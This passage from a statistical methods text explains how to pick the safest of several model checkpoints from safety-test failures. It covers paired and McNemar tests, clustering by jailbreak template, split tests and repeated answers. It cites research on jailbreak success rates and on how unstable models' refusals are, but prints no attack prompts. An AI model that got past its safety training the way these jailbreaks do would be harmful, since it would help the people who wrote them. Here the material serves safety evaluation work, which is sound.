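Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. On many tests, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the variance of one model's score, or half of what it would be if the models answered separate questions. Half of 0.058 is 0.029, almost exactly the figure in the middle row of the table. Wang's data all come from tests of correct answers, so this halving is only a starting point for safety failures.

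The saving tends to be limited to about half because a model's answers are partly random, so a checkpoint may fail an item on one attempt and pass it on the next. Wang describes the spread of item difficulty with a beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's average score. If the failure probabilities follow that distribution, two checkpoints with the same chance of failing each item will still share only about half their failures when each answers once.

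The underlying weaknesses can be much more alike than that. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests and attacked them with 3,212 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around such training. They took 20 answers per prompt from each model and correlated the models' rates of non-refusal across prompts, correcting for the randomness of the answers:

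| What two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety training in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Even models with neither in common had trouble with many of the same prompts, so shared items should help in almost any comparison. Checkpoints from the same pretraining run should benefit most. But correlations between single answers will be lower than these corrected figures, and the jailbreaks succeeded far more often than 4% of the time. Early and late checkpoints may also differ in more than the order of their training examples.

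A pilot run can replace these guesses. The developer gives every checkpoint the same few hundred items and counts the discordant ones for each pair. With 300 items and 3% of them discordant, each pair will have about nine, so the estimated variance for one pair could easily be off by a third. Averaging over all 190 pairs gives a steadier estimate, though the pairs are not independent because they share the same twenty checkpoints and the same items. Item-by-item verdicts from a similar earlier training run may be a good substitute for a pilot if the developer has kept them.

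Overestimating how much the checkpoints' failures overlap can make the test too small. A developer who assumes complete overlap and uses 1,270 items will have only about a 50% chance of discarding all nineteen worse checkpoints if the true overlap is three-quarters, and roughly a 3% chance if the failures overlap no more than they would at random. Underestimating the overlap only means collecting more answers than necessary, so a developer who is unsure should err on the side of assuming too little.

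### An example with four checkpoints

A developer tests four checkpoints on the same 2,000 items. A fails 40, B fails 58, C fails 44 and D fails 90. The developer compares each checkpoint with the other three, so they divide the 5% error level by three, which gives a Bonferroni critical value of 2.13.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 58 | 44 | 90 |
| Failures shared with A | 28 | 30 | 26 |
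| Items that only A fails | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Items that only this checkpoint fails | 30 | 14 | 64 |
| Excess failures over A | 18 | 4 | 50 |
| Margin, paired analysis | 13.8 | 10.4 | 18.6 |
| Margin, treating the samples as independent | 20.8 | 19.3 | 23.8 |

The margins are easiest to follow as numbers of failures. A and B have 42 discordant items and differ by 18 failures, so the standard error of the difference is

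$$\sqrt{42-\frac{18^2}{2{,}000}}=6.47,$$

and 2.13 times that is 13.8. B's excess of 18 is larger, so the developer discards B. D goes too, by a wide margin. C has only four more failures than A and stays, and A stays because it has the fewest. Nothing else needs checking, since A is the only checkpoint that did better than C.

If the developer ignores the pairing, the standard error for A and B is $\sqrt{40\times0.98+58\times0.971}=9.77$. The margin becomes 20.8 failures, so B stays in the retained set with A and C. Both analyses use the same failure counts, but the paired one also uses the fact that B failed 28 of the 40 items that A failed.

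Pairing also lowers the limit on how much worse A could be than the safest checkpoint. C is the only other checkpoint that could be the safest. A had four fewer failures than C, and luck could plausibly account for a difference of 10.4, so A is at most 6.4 failures per 2,000 items (0.32 percentage points) worse than the safest. Without pairing, the limit would be 0.76 points.

### Common random numbers

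Engineers have long used the same idea, called *common random numbers*, in computer simulations. To compare designs for a warehouse or a queue, they give every design the same random arrivals, so that no design looks better just because it happened to get fewer of them. The shared test items correspond to these arrivals.

*Using Common Random Numbers and Control Variates in Multiple-Comparison Procedures* (Yang and Nelson, 1991) adapted MCB, Dunnett's test and Tukey's method to such data. When a difference existed, the adapted versions were more likely than the standard ones to produce an interval that contained the true difference and excluded zero.

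Nelson and Matejcik (1995), in *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation*, then gave two ways to choose the sample size. One uses Bonferroni's inequality and is always cautious. The other is exact if the dependence between systems has a particular form, and may otherwise exceed its error level slightly. Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005), in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, set out the second procedure, which has two stages. For checkpoints it would run like this:

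1. Give all the checkpoints the same first batch of $n_0$ items.
2. Estimate $S^2$, the variance of a difference, averaged over all pairs of checkpoints.
3. Calculate the total number of items, $N=(d\,S/\delta)^2$, rounded up, where $d$ is a critical value like Dunnett's. If $N$ is no larger than $n_0$, the first batch is enough.
4. Run the remaining items on every checkpoint, and choose the one with the fewest failures over both stages.

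At 95% confidence, the chosen checkpoint is then within $\delta$ of the safest. In the earlier calculation, with separate items and failure rates near 4%, this guarantee required about 1,300 items per checkpoint for a $\delta$ of two percentage points. If pairing halves the variance, about 660 shared items are enough. The procedure includes a pilot, and its items count towards the total.

The particular form of dependence is *sphericity*, meaning that the differences between pairs of checkpoints all have the same variance. Failure data can easily violate this condition. In the four-checkpoint example, A has 24 discordant items with C but 78 with D.

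In *Multiple Comparisons with the Best Using Common Random Numbers for Steady-State Simulations*, Nakayama tried MCB both ways on four simulated queues, with intervals meant to be right 90% of the time. In the longest runs, with all the random numbers shared, the intervals that assumed sphericity were right 82.6% of the time, while those that used Bonferroni's inequality and a separate variance for each pair were right 94.2% of the time. The four-checkpoint example above uses the second method, which needs no assumption about the form of $\Sigma$.

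Nakayama nevertheless recommends the Bonferroni version only for five systems or fewer, because with more systems its larger critical value outweighs the benefit of common random numbers. That advice probably doesn't apply to checkpoints, because Nakayama divided each simulation into only five batches, which leaves little data for estimating each pair's variance. For twenty systems at the 5% level, the Bonferroni critical value would then be about 5.5, against roughly 2.7 with a pooled variance. With thousands of items, the values are 2.79 and 2.63, a small difference compared with the benefit of halving the variance.

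### McNemar's test

The usual test for two sets of pass-or-fail results on the same items is *McNemar's test*, from 1947. If two checkpoints are equally safe, each discordant item is equally likely to count against either, like a coin toss. B fails 30 of its 42 discordant items with A. A fair coin would give 30 or more heads in 42 tosses only 0.4% of the time. That is below the 1.67% allowed for each of the three comparisons, so the exact test agrees with the paired margin. C fails 14 of its 24 discordant items with A, and a fair coin would give 14 or more heads in 24 tosses 27% of the time.

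The coin-toss version is especially useful for rare failures because it doesn't need a normal approximation, but it can't discard a checkpoint on very few discordant items. With twenty checkpoints, each comparison has an error allowance of 0.263%. If two checkpoints are equally safe, the chance that eight discordant items all count against a given one is 0.39%, so the exact test needs at least nine, however many items both checkpoints pass.

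In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend a *mid-p* version of the test over the exact one, which they consider too cautious. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. If two checkpoints differ on eight items and all eight favor the same checkpoint, the one-sided mid-p value is 0.195%, which is low enough to be significant.

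The standard method for comparing several systems begins with *Cochran's Q*, an extension of McNemar's test that checks whether all the systems have the same success rate. *Peruvian License Plate Recognition at the Edge*, for example, compares plate-reading systems on the same plates using Cochran's Q, followed by exact McNemar tests of every pair with a correction for multiple comparisons. MCB needs neither the equality test nor the comparison of every pair.

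Paired tests still need a correction for multiple comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs of models found at least one false difference 19% of the time, and Bonferroni's correction reduced this to 4.2%.

Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models of about seven billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly whether or not the analysis used pairing, and three of those five remained significant after the correction. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from roughly 1.6 percentage points to 1.3, but no pair was close enough to the significance threshold for this to change the count.

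### Resampling whole items

The bootstrap also works with shared items, as long as each draw takes an item together with every checkpoint's verdict on it. Resampling each checkpoint's verdicts separately would destroy the overlap that makes pairing useful. The licence-plate study preserves the overlap by resampling plates instead of predictions.

Wang shows how much testing on the same items can matter by comparing two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The second run scored higher throughout, but when Wang resampled the problems separately for each run, the first run scored higher in many of the resamples. When Wang resampled them jointly for both runs, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging helps compare training runs,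 but it can't help choose among the five checkpoints because it merges their results.

Resampling rows can also supply the critical value for MCB. For a given control checkpoint, the computer takes these steps:

1. It draws $n$ rows at random with replacement and recalculates the difference between the control's failure rate and each rival's.
2. It subtracts the difference in the original data, which leaves only the resampling noise, and divides by the standard error.
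3. It records the largest result among the rivals.
4. After thousands of repetitions, it takes the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

This value replaces the 2.13 in the four-checkpoint example, and it will often be slightly smaller because Bonferroni's inequality ignores the correlation between comparisons. *Simultaneous Inference of Multiple Binary Endpoints in Biomedical Research* describes a similar procedure by Westfall and Young, which resamples rows to adjust p-values and so avoids having to estimate the correlations.

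The bootstrap does not work for two checkpoints with no discordant items, just as it does not work for a checkpoint with no failures. When a pair has only a few discordant items, McNemar's test is more reliable.

### Items written from one template

All these methods treat the items as independent draws, but test writers often produce items in batches, which statisticians call *clusters*. They may put many harmful requests into one jailbreak template, paraphrase one question several times or translate it into several languages. A checkpoint that fails one item from a template may well fail others from it, so ten items from one template give less information than ten independent items.

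Correlation between questions in the same batch can greatly increase the standard error of a single model's score. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with *clustered* ones, which allow for this correlation. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

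For a comparison, the developer should apply the correction to the differences. If a template is equally hard for both checkpoints, its difficulty cancels out. Trouble comes from templates that affect one checkpoint and not the other. Let $T_c$ be the sum of the +1, −1 and 0 scores in cluster $c$, after subtracting the overall average from each score. The clustered standard error is then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c T_c^2}.$$

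When every item is its own cluster, this is the ordinary paired formula.

In the example of A and B, the 2,000 items might consist of 200 templates with ten requests each. B's 30 solo failures might all come from three templates, and A's 12 from two others, with six each. The standard error of the difference would then rise from 6.5 failures to 19.2, and the margin from 13.8 to 41, because the comparison would really be between three templates and two. B's excess of 18 failures would fall well short of the new margin, so it would no longer justify discarding B.

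McNemar's test has the same problem. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compares patients' answers with those of their relatives, uses a correction by Durkalski and colleagues because each pair of people answered several questions. When clusters are of equal size, the corrected statistic is the squared total difference divided by the sum of the squared cluster differences. For A and B, the statistic is $18^2/372=0.87$ with the correction and $18^2/42=7.7$ without it. It must exceed 4.5 to be significant at this error level.

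In a bootstrap, the developer resamples whole clusters instead of single items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases, resampling each question together with all its versions. Resampling clusters doesn't work when there are very few of them, and five templates are too few for either a bootstrap or a normal approximation.

Some tests have two kinds of clusters. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, 1,212 of the prompts combine 91 templates with 300 harmful requests. Two prompts may be similar because they share a template or a request, so clustering by template alone leaves out part of the correlation. A common solution is to calculate the variance of the difference once with templates as clusters and once with requests as clusters, add the two, and subtract the ordinary paired variance, which the sum includes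 twice.

Mandujano Reyes recommends a *mixed model*, a regression that includes random effects for each cluster and for each question within it. The question effect is essential because without it, the standard error in the MMLU-Pro comparison went back up to 1.57 points, about the same as with no pairing. In a jailbreak comparison, where the clusters are templates, this model gives each template the same effect on every checkpoint, so the effect cancels out of every difference. To allow for templates that defeat one checkpoint and not another, the developer has to add a random effect for each combination of checkpoint and template.

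How common such templates are depends on how closely the checkpoints are related. Chang and colleagues took pairs of templates whose success rates on one model differed by 10 to 20 percentage points, and checked whether the same template was ahead on a second model. The order reversed only 2.2% of the time when both models came from the same pretraining run, but 25% of the time when they came from separate runs on the same data. Template effects should therefore largely cancel out when comparing checkpoints from one run, but they could easily dominate a comparison of checkpoints from different runs.

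Clusters also change the sample-size calculation. If each template has $m$ items and the differences within a template have a correlation of $r$, the variance is $1+(m-1)r$ times as large. With ten items per template and a correlation of 0.2, the required number of items rises from 1,920 to about 5,400, more than the 3,770 needed with separate, independent items. Adding more items to the same templates does little to improve precision. With one item per template, the developer would need only 1,920 items, but would have to write 1,920 templates instead of about 540.

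## Methods that hold under any correlation between checkpoints

The sample-size rule of Artman and colleagues requires the whole covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which has 210 separate entries for 20 checkpoints and 5,050 for 100. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) point out in *The Model Confidence Set* that such a matrix is hard to estimate reliably when there are many candidates relative to the sample size.

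In a safety test, the useful sample is smaller than the number of items, because an item that every checkpoint passes contains almost no information about how failures overlap. Suppose a developer tests 100 checkpoints on 2,000 items, and only 60 of the items make any checkpoint fail. All 5,050 estimated variances and covariances then depend on those 60 items. The estimated matrix is also *singular*, which means that some weighted sum of the checkpoints' scores appears to have no noise, and that a test can't use the matrix if it has to invert it.

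Estimates for single pairs can be badly wrong too. If every pair is expected to have nine discordant items, about 2% of pairs will have three or fewer by chance. That is about 105 of the 4,950 pairs from 100 checkpoints, and a sample-size calculation for any of them would give at most a third of the correct sample size. If the correlations in the matrix are too high, the critical constants $c_i$ can be too low, and the risk of discarding the safest checkpoint then exceeds 5%.

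Bonferroni's correction avoids most of this because it needs the noise for only one pair of checkpoints at a time, but its critical value rises with the number of candidates. Splitting the test items into two sets removes the need for that correction.

### Choosing the rival on one half and testing on the other

Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, reduce the question of whether a checkpoint could be the safest to a single comparison. For checkpoint $r$, the developer takes these steps:

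1. Divide the items at random into a selection half and a testing half.
2. On the selection half, find the strongest rival, $s$. In the simplest version, this is the checkpoint other than $r$ with the fewest failures.
3. On the testing half, count the discordant items between $r$ and $s$, and call the number $m$. Call the number of extra failures by $r$ the excess, $e$.
4. Discard $r$ if

$$e>1.645\sqrt{m-\frac{e^2}{n_1}},$$

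where $n_1$ is the number of items in the testing half. This is the paired margin again, with the critical value for a single test.

5. Repeat for every checkpoint, and retain those that survive.

Checkpoints A, B, C and D from the earlier example failed 40, 58, 44 and 90 of 2,000 shared items. Suppose each checkpoint's failures divide evenly between the halves. A has the fewest failures in the selection half, so it is the rival for B, C and D. In the testing half, B has 9 more failures than A and the margin is 7.5, so B is eliminated. D has 25 more than A and its margin is 10.2, so D is eliminated too. C has only 2 more than A, well within its margin of 5.7, so C remains. A's rival is C, which has more failures than A, so A also remains. The paired margins left the same two checkpoints.

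A *noise-adjusted* version chooses the rival with the largest lead over $r$ relative to the noise in that lead. A rival that is 9 failures ahead with 15 discordant items leads by 2.3 standard errors, while one that is 10 ahead with 60 discordant items leads by only 1.3, so the first is the better choice. In one simulation by Kim and Ramdas, 98 of the 100 candidates had twenty times the variance of the other two. The noise-adjusted version discarded an inferior candidate 84% of the time, and the simple version did so 4% of the time.

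If $r$ is the safest checkpoint, no rival has a lower failure rate, so the expected excess is zero or negative whichever rival the developer picks. The developer picks the rival without using the testing half, so the last step is an ordinary test with a 5% risk of error. The number of candidates and the correlation between their failures don't affect this risk. If the noise estimates from the selection half are poor, the developer may pick a weak rival and lose power, but the risk of discarding the safest checkpoint does not rise.

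Without the split, the test would discard the safest checkpoints too often. Suppose twenty equally safe checkpoints are each tested on their own items. For each checkpoint, the developer picks the best of the others and makes the comparison on the same data, using a critical value of 1.645. Each checkpoint then has about a 33% chance of being discarded. MCB corrects for this by using a higher critical value, and the split test does so by making the comparison on fresh items.

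### The price of splitting

With half the items, the standard error is $\sqrt2$ times as large, so the split test's margin is $1.645\sqrt2=2.33$ standard errors of the full sample. Bonferroni's correction gives the same margin for six checkpoints and a larger one for more than six. But the split test's observed gaps are noisier, which makes it harder to discard every worse checkpoint at once.

The next table gives the number of shared items needed for an 80% chance of discarding every worse checkpoint. It assumes that the safest checkpoint fails 2% of items, and that each of the others fails 4%, including three-quarters of the items the safest fails. It also assumes that the split test always finds the right rival.

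| Checkpoints | Bonferroni on paired results | Split test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 975 | 1,465 |
| 20 | 1,920 | 2,310 |
| 100 | 2,810 | 3,020 |
| 500 | 3,700 | 3,700 |

On this measure, splitting helps only when there are about 500 checkpoints or more. A less demanding target is an 80% chance of discarding each worse checkpoint, considered separately. With that target and twenty checkpoints, the split test needs about 6% fewer items, but occasionally picking the wrong rival would probably cancel out that reduction.

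The result also depends on the split. The method eliminated checkpoint B when the failures divided evenly, but over many random splits with A as its rival, it would eliminate B only about two-thirds of the time. Kim and Ramdas therefore average the test statistic over 10 or 50 random splits and set the threshold by a subsampling method. In one setting, averaging over ten splits raised the power of the simple version from 50% to 73%. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization*, develop a similar method for a much wider class of problems and suggest swapping the two halves and combining the results by majority vote. However developers combine splits, they should fix the number in advance so that they can't keep trying new splits until a favourite survives.

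### Rivals that hide the safest checkpoint

The split test loses power when the developer picks a rival that is hardly better than $r$. Kim and Ramdas call the troublesome rivals the *confusion set*. If $p_*$ is the lowest failure rate, rival $k$ belongs to this set when

$$\frac{p_r-p_*}{2}\ \le\ p_k-p_*\ \le\ C_n\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of checkpoints, $n$ is the number of items in each half, and $C_n$ is a factor that grows with $n$, as slowly as one likes.

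Suppose $r$ fails 4% of the time and the safest checkpoint fails 2%. Adding a checkpoint that fails 2.5% of the time does no harm, because picking it still leaves a gap of 1.5 points to detect. Adding one that fails 20% of the time is also harmless, because it will practically never have the fewest failures. But a checkpoint that fails 3.8% of the time may have the fewest failures in the selection half by chance, leaving the developer to detect a gap of 0.2 points.

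If the confusion set has $\tau$ members, the gap that the test can reliably detect is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max(1,\ln\tau)}{n}}.$$

Kim and Ramdas prove that no valid test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The total number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula, so adding hundreds of clearly less safe checkpoints barely weakens the test.

One of their simulations shows how much a large confusion set can reduce power. One candidate was better than 99 equally good others by a tenth of a standard deviation, and there were 1,000 observations in all. For uncorrelated scores, testing one inferior candidate against the known leader on half the data would have had about 47% power. The split test had 22%, because one of the other 98 inferior candidates usually looked better than the leader in the selection half. A group of similar checkpoints from late in a training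 run could reduce power in the same way.

### Three kinds of coverage

When several checkpoints tie for safest, a guarantee that the retained set contains "the safest" is ambiguous. Suppose A and B both fail 2% of the time and all the others fail more. A 95% guarantee could mean any of the following:

- **Weak coverage:** the set contains at least one of A and B with probability at least 95%.
- **Pointwise coverage:** the set contains A with probability at least 95%, and the same is true of B.
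- **Uniform coverage:** the set contains both A and B together with probability at least 95%.

A procedure that tossed a coin to decide which of the two to keep would have perfect weak coverage but would keep A only half the time. MCB and the split test provide pointwise coverage. In the simulations of Kim and Ramdas, the noise-adjusted test kept both of two tied candidates about 90% of the time. With ten tied candidates, it kept all ten only 72% of the time, although on average it discarded about one in twenty of them.

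Weak coverage is enough for a team that will release a single checkpoint, because discarding A does no harm if the equally safe B remains. Pointwise coverage is stronger, so it is also enough. The team needs uniform coverage if it wants to claim that every discarded checkpoint is worse than the safest, since discarding either A or B would make that claim false. When only one checkpoint is the safest, the three guarantees are the same.

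The split test can provide uniform coverage if the developer divides the error level by the number of checkpoints. With twenty checkpoints, the critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.81. A less conservative version first screens the checkpoints on one half of the data, then divides the error level by the number that remain. In the simulations, this version kept all the tied checkpoints about 96% of the time.

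### Eliminating candidates one at a time

The *model confidence set* of Hansen and colleagues comes from economic forecasting and is designed to give uniform coverage. The analyst first tests whether all the candidates are equally good. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the worst performer and tests the rest, repeating this until a test no longer rejects. The remaining candidates form the set. The critical values come from the bootstrap, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate $\Sigma$.

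Errors need not accumulate when the analyst tests repeatedly at the same error level. If all the inferior candidates have been eliminated before a good one is at risk, the analyst can lose a good candidate only by wrongly rejecting the hypothesis that the remaining ones are equal. Hansen and colleagues simulated 100 models with 250 observations and a 90% confidence level. The true means were evenly spaced, with the best and worst about 0.63 standard deviations apart. The final set contained the best model about 97% of the time. It kept 32 models on average when their losses were uncorrelated, and only 8 when the correlation was 0.95.

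However, Kim and Ramdas describe a gap in the proof that the statistician Johanna Ziegel pointed out. The proof assumes that each test is valid for a fixed group of candidates, but the data determine which group remains at each step. This doesn't necessarily mean that the method fails. In the original simulations with 100 equally good models, the set contained all of them 87% to 88% of the time, slightly below the intended 90%.

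The method can also have little chance of detecting a single checkpoint that is safer than all the others. One version of the equality test checks whether any checkpoint is clearly worse than the group's average. If one checkpoint fails 2% of the time and nineteen fail 4%, the average is 3.9%, so each of the nineteen is only 0.1 percentage points worse than average. Another version uses the largest difference between any two checkpoints and doesn't have this weakness.

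### Confidence limits for ranks

In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) estimate the range of ranks that each candidate could plausibly hold. One of their examples compares five areas of the United States by how far children from poorer families rise in income. For one area, Trenton, they calculate simultaneous confidence intervals for its difference from each of the other four. Linton is clearly better, Albany is clearly worse, and the other two comparisons are undecided, so Trenton could rank anywhere from second to fourth.

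To apply this to checkpoints, the developer keeps every checkpoint that could rank first, meaning that no rival is significantly safer. This is essentially MCB with a critical value from resampling whole items. The same approach can produce a shortlist of the checkpoints that could be among the safest three. Resampling the data and recording how each checkpoint's rank varies is simpler but not valid, because it can miss the true rank too often when there are more than two candidates, as Mogstad and colleagues show. *csranks* (2024) describes a free program for the valid method.

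### Comparing with a weighted average of rivals

Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024), in *Winners with Confidence*, use every item for testing. For each item, they calculate each rival's average score on the other items, then compare $r$'s result on that item with a weighted average of the rivals' results. Rival $s$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda\hat p_s}$, so rivals with fewer failures count for more. They then average the differences over all the items and apply the usual 1.645 threshold. The weights are necessary because, if they picked a single best rival for each item, changing one item could change the chosen rival for many others, and the average would no longer be approximately normal.

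Choosing $\lambda$ could be difficult when failure rates are low. In theory, $\lambda$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. With 2,000 items and a $\lambda$ of 45 (about $\sqrt n$), a rival that fails 2% of the time gets only about 2.5 times the weight of one that fails 4% of the time. Eighteen rivals that fail 4% of the time would together easily outweigh it. Zhang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ from the data and allow larger values when the outcomes vary little, which should help.

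The proof also assumes that no weighted mixture of the candidates' scores is almost free of noise. Two neighbouring checkpoints that disagree on one item in a thousand come close to breaking this condition. The free program documented in CRAN's *Package {argminCS}* needs only a table of results with one row per item and one column per model.

### Error, power and running time

Kim and Ramdas compared all these methods on 100 candidates and 1,000 simulated observations, at the 5% error level. The table shows two settings with strong correlation (0.8 between neighbouring candidates). In the "lone leader" setting, one candidate leads the other 99 by 0.1 standard deviations. In the "three leaders" setting, the tested candidate trails three tied leaders by 0.05 standard deviations, and the other 96 are far worse. Power is the chance of discarding one particular inferior candidate, not all of them.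 The false discards come from the "three leaders" setting, modified so that the tested candidate is as good as the leaders.

| Method | Power, lone leader | Power, three leaders | False discards | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split test, simple | 50.1% | 42.6% | 4.7% | 0.007 |
| Split test, noise-adjusted | 93.1% | 47.7% | 4.6% | 0.010 |
| Noise-adjusted, ten splits | 98.8% | 69.7% | 5.2% | 10.8 |
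| Zhang and colleagues | 18.1% | 78.6% | 6.7% | 0.090 |
| Mogstad and colleagues | 98.0% | 38.0% | 0.6% | 0.012 |
| Model confidence set | 0.8% | 64.6% | 4.0% | 28.9 |
| Bonferroni | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.008 |

The time for the model confidence set is for 100 bootstrap samples. With the program's default of 5,000, it took over ten minutes.

The Bonferroni results are misleading for anyone planning to use paired tests. In the lone-leader setting, the method's power fell from 15% to 2.5% as the correlation rose, whereas pairing should make power rise. The published figures match a test that treats the candidates' scores as independent. With pairing, Bonferroni's correction would have given about 96% power in the lone-leader setting and over 20% with three leaders. The split test would still have clearly more power with three leaders, because Bonferroni's correction also adjusts for 96 comparisons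 with clearly worse candidates.

The method of Zhang and colleagues had the highest power with three leaders, but it also discarded too many good candidates. In a separate experiment, it still discarded too many when the samples were larger. In another experiment, with up to 1,000 candidates, most of them very noisy, its power fell almost to the 5% error level, while the split test remained much more powerful.

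Both teams also analysed pass-or-fail results from a class competition in which 39 student models classified 1,236 test cases. In the analysis by Kim and Ramdas, the noise-adjusted test with 50 splits retained about 20 models on average. The method of Zhang and colleagues retained 25, the rank method 29, Bonferroni's correction 30 and the model confidence set 37. Nobody knows which model was truly the best, so these figures cannot show which method makes the fewest mistakes.

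### When a few items carry all the information

The guarantees for the split test are for large samples, and 2,000 items may be a small sample if only a few are discordant. The theorem of Kim and Ramdas limits the error of the normal approximation by a constant times a quantity that depends on the shape of the data. For two equally safe checkpoints with a share $q$ of discordant items, this quantity works out to

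$$\min\left(1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1q}}\right).$$

Here $n_1q$ is the expected number of discordant items in the testing half. The quantity is 0.1 when that number is 100 and 0.5 when it is 4. The approximation doesn't get worse with more candidates or better with more items that both checkpoints pass.

The normal approximation makes three discordant items that all count against $r$ look significant when they are not, as in the earlier comparison of no failures with three. The approximation's errors largely cancel across the possible numbers of discordant items, so the overall risk is still about 5% when the average number is four or five. Even so, a result based on three discordant items is not strong evidence.

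Using the exact McNemar test instead of the normal test in the last step solves this problem. If $r$ is the safest, each discordant item has at most a 50% chance of counting against $r$, whichever rival was chosen in the selection half. The 5% limit then holds for any number of independent items and any correlation between checkpoints. The exact test needs at least five discordant items in the testing half, or about ten in the whole test. With Bonferroni's correction and no split, it needs at least nine discordant items for 20 checkpoints and eleven for 100.

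But an exact test can't help the developer find the right rival. Suppose the safest of twenty checkpoints fails 0.2% of the time, the others fail 0.4%, and all twenty fail independently. In a selection half of 500 items, the safest will fail once on average and the others twice each. If ties are broken at random, the developer will pick the safest as the rival only about one time in seven.

### Choosing between the methods

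Exact paired tests with Bonferroni's correction are probably the best default for up to a few dozen checkpoints on shared items. They use all the items for every comparison, work when failures are rare and don't depend on a random split. Standard MCB with Dunnett's critical value is better when each checkpoint has its own items and there are many failures, because it accounts for the control shared by all the comparisons. When the items are shared and many are discordant, a resampled critical value, as in the rank method, can reduce the margin a little further.

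The split test is most useful when there are hundreds of candidates, most of them clearly worse than the best few, and each half of the test contains dozens of discordant items for the comparisons that matter. A developer with twenty similar checkpoints and a handful of failures each would gain little from it.

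## Allowing for random answers and mistaken judges

A failure count can be off because of luck in the choice of items, randomness in a checkpoint's answers, or mistakes by the *judge*, meaning the person, classifier or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. A test with more items averages out luck in the items and the answers, but it doesn't remove the bias from a judge that is consistently harsher on one checkpoint than on another.

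### More items or more answers per item

Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that a checkpoint fails item $i$ when it answers once. If the developer takes $m$ answers to each of $n$ items and averages all the verdicts, the variance of the measured failure rate is

$$\frac1n\left(V_{\text{item}}+\frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{m}\right),\qquad V_{\text{item}}=\text{Var}(\pi_i),\quad V_{\text{answer}}=\text{E}\big[\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\big].$$

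$V_{\text{item}}$ measures how much the failure probability varies from item to item, and $V_{\text{answer}}$ measures how much answers to the same item vary at random. With one answer per item, they add up to the binomial variance $p(1-p)$, so the sample sizes calculated so far allow for random answers.

Adding a new item averages out both kinds of noise, while repeating an item averages out only one. If items are free and the total number of answers is fixed, one answer per item is therefore best. Repeats are worthwhile only when good items are scarce or expensive.

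Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little randomness to average out. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Treating the five runs as separate problems made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. Repeats of one item are a cluster, like requests written from one template. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, propose a method for dividing a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats. With 1,100 answers per model configuration on another programming test, it gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, and the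 median reduction was 30.6%.

Repeats help more when two checkpoints answer the same items, because pairing removes the variation in item difficulty that both checkpoints share but not the randomness of their answers. The variance formula still holds, with $V_{\text{item}}$ as the variance of the difference between their failure probabilities and $V_{\text{answer}}$ as the sum of their answer variances. Wang found that the answers usually contributed more noise than the items in such comparisons. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error from the items was typically less than half that from the answers.

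In the earlier example of twenty checkpoints with failure rates of 2% and 4%, the test needed 1,920 shared items if each rival shared three-quarters of the safest checkpoint's failures. If $V_{\text{answer}}$ is four times $V_{\text{item}}$, repeats have this effect:

| Answers per item | Items needed | Answers per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| 2 | 1,150 | 2,310 |
| 5 | 690 | 3,460 |
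| 10 | 540 | 5,380 |

Five answers per item reduce the writing by almost two-thirds but require 80% more answers. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the cheapest number of repeats for one model. Adapted to $k$ checkpoints that all answer every item, it is

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{V_{\text{item}}}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of an item}}{k\times\text{cost of an answer}}}.$$

With twenty checkpoints, if writing an item costs as much as generating and judging 100 answers, the best number of answers per item from each checkpoint is four or five.

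### How often a single answer is typical

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured this randomness by giving 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four *temperatures* (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers.

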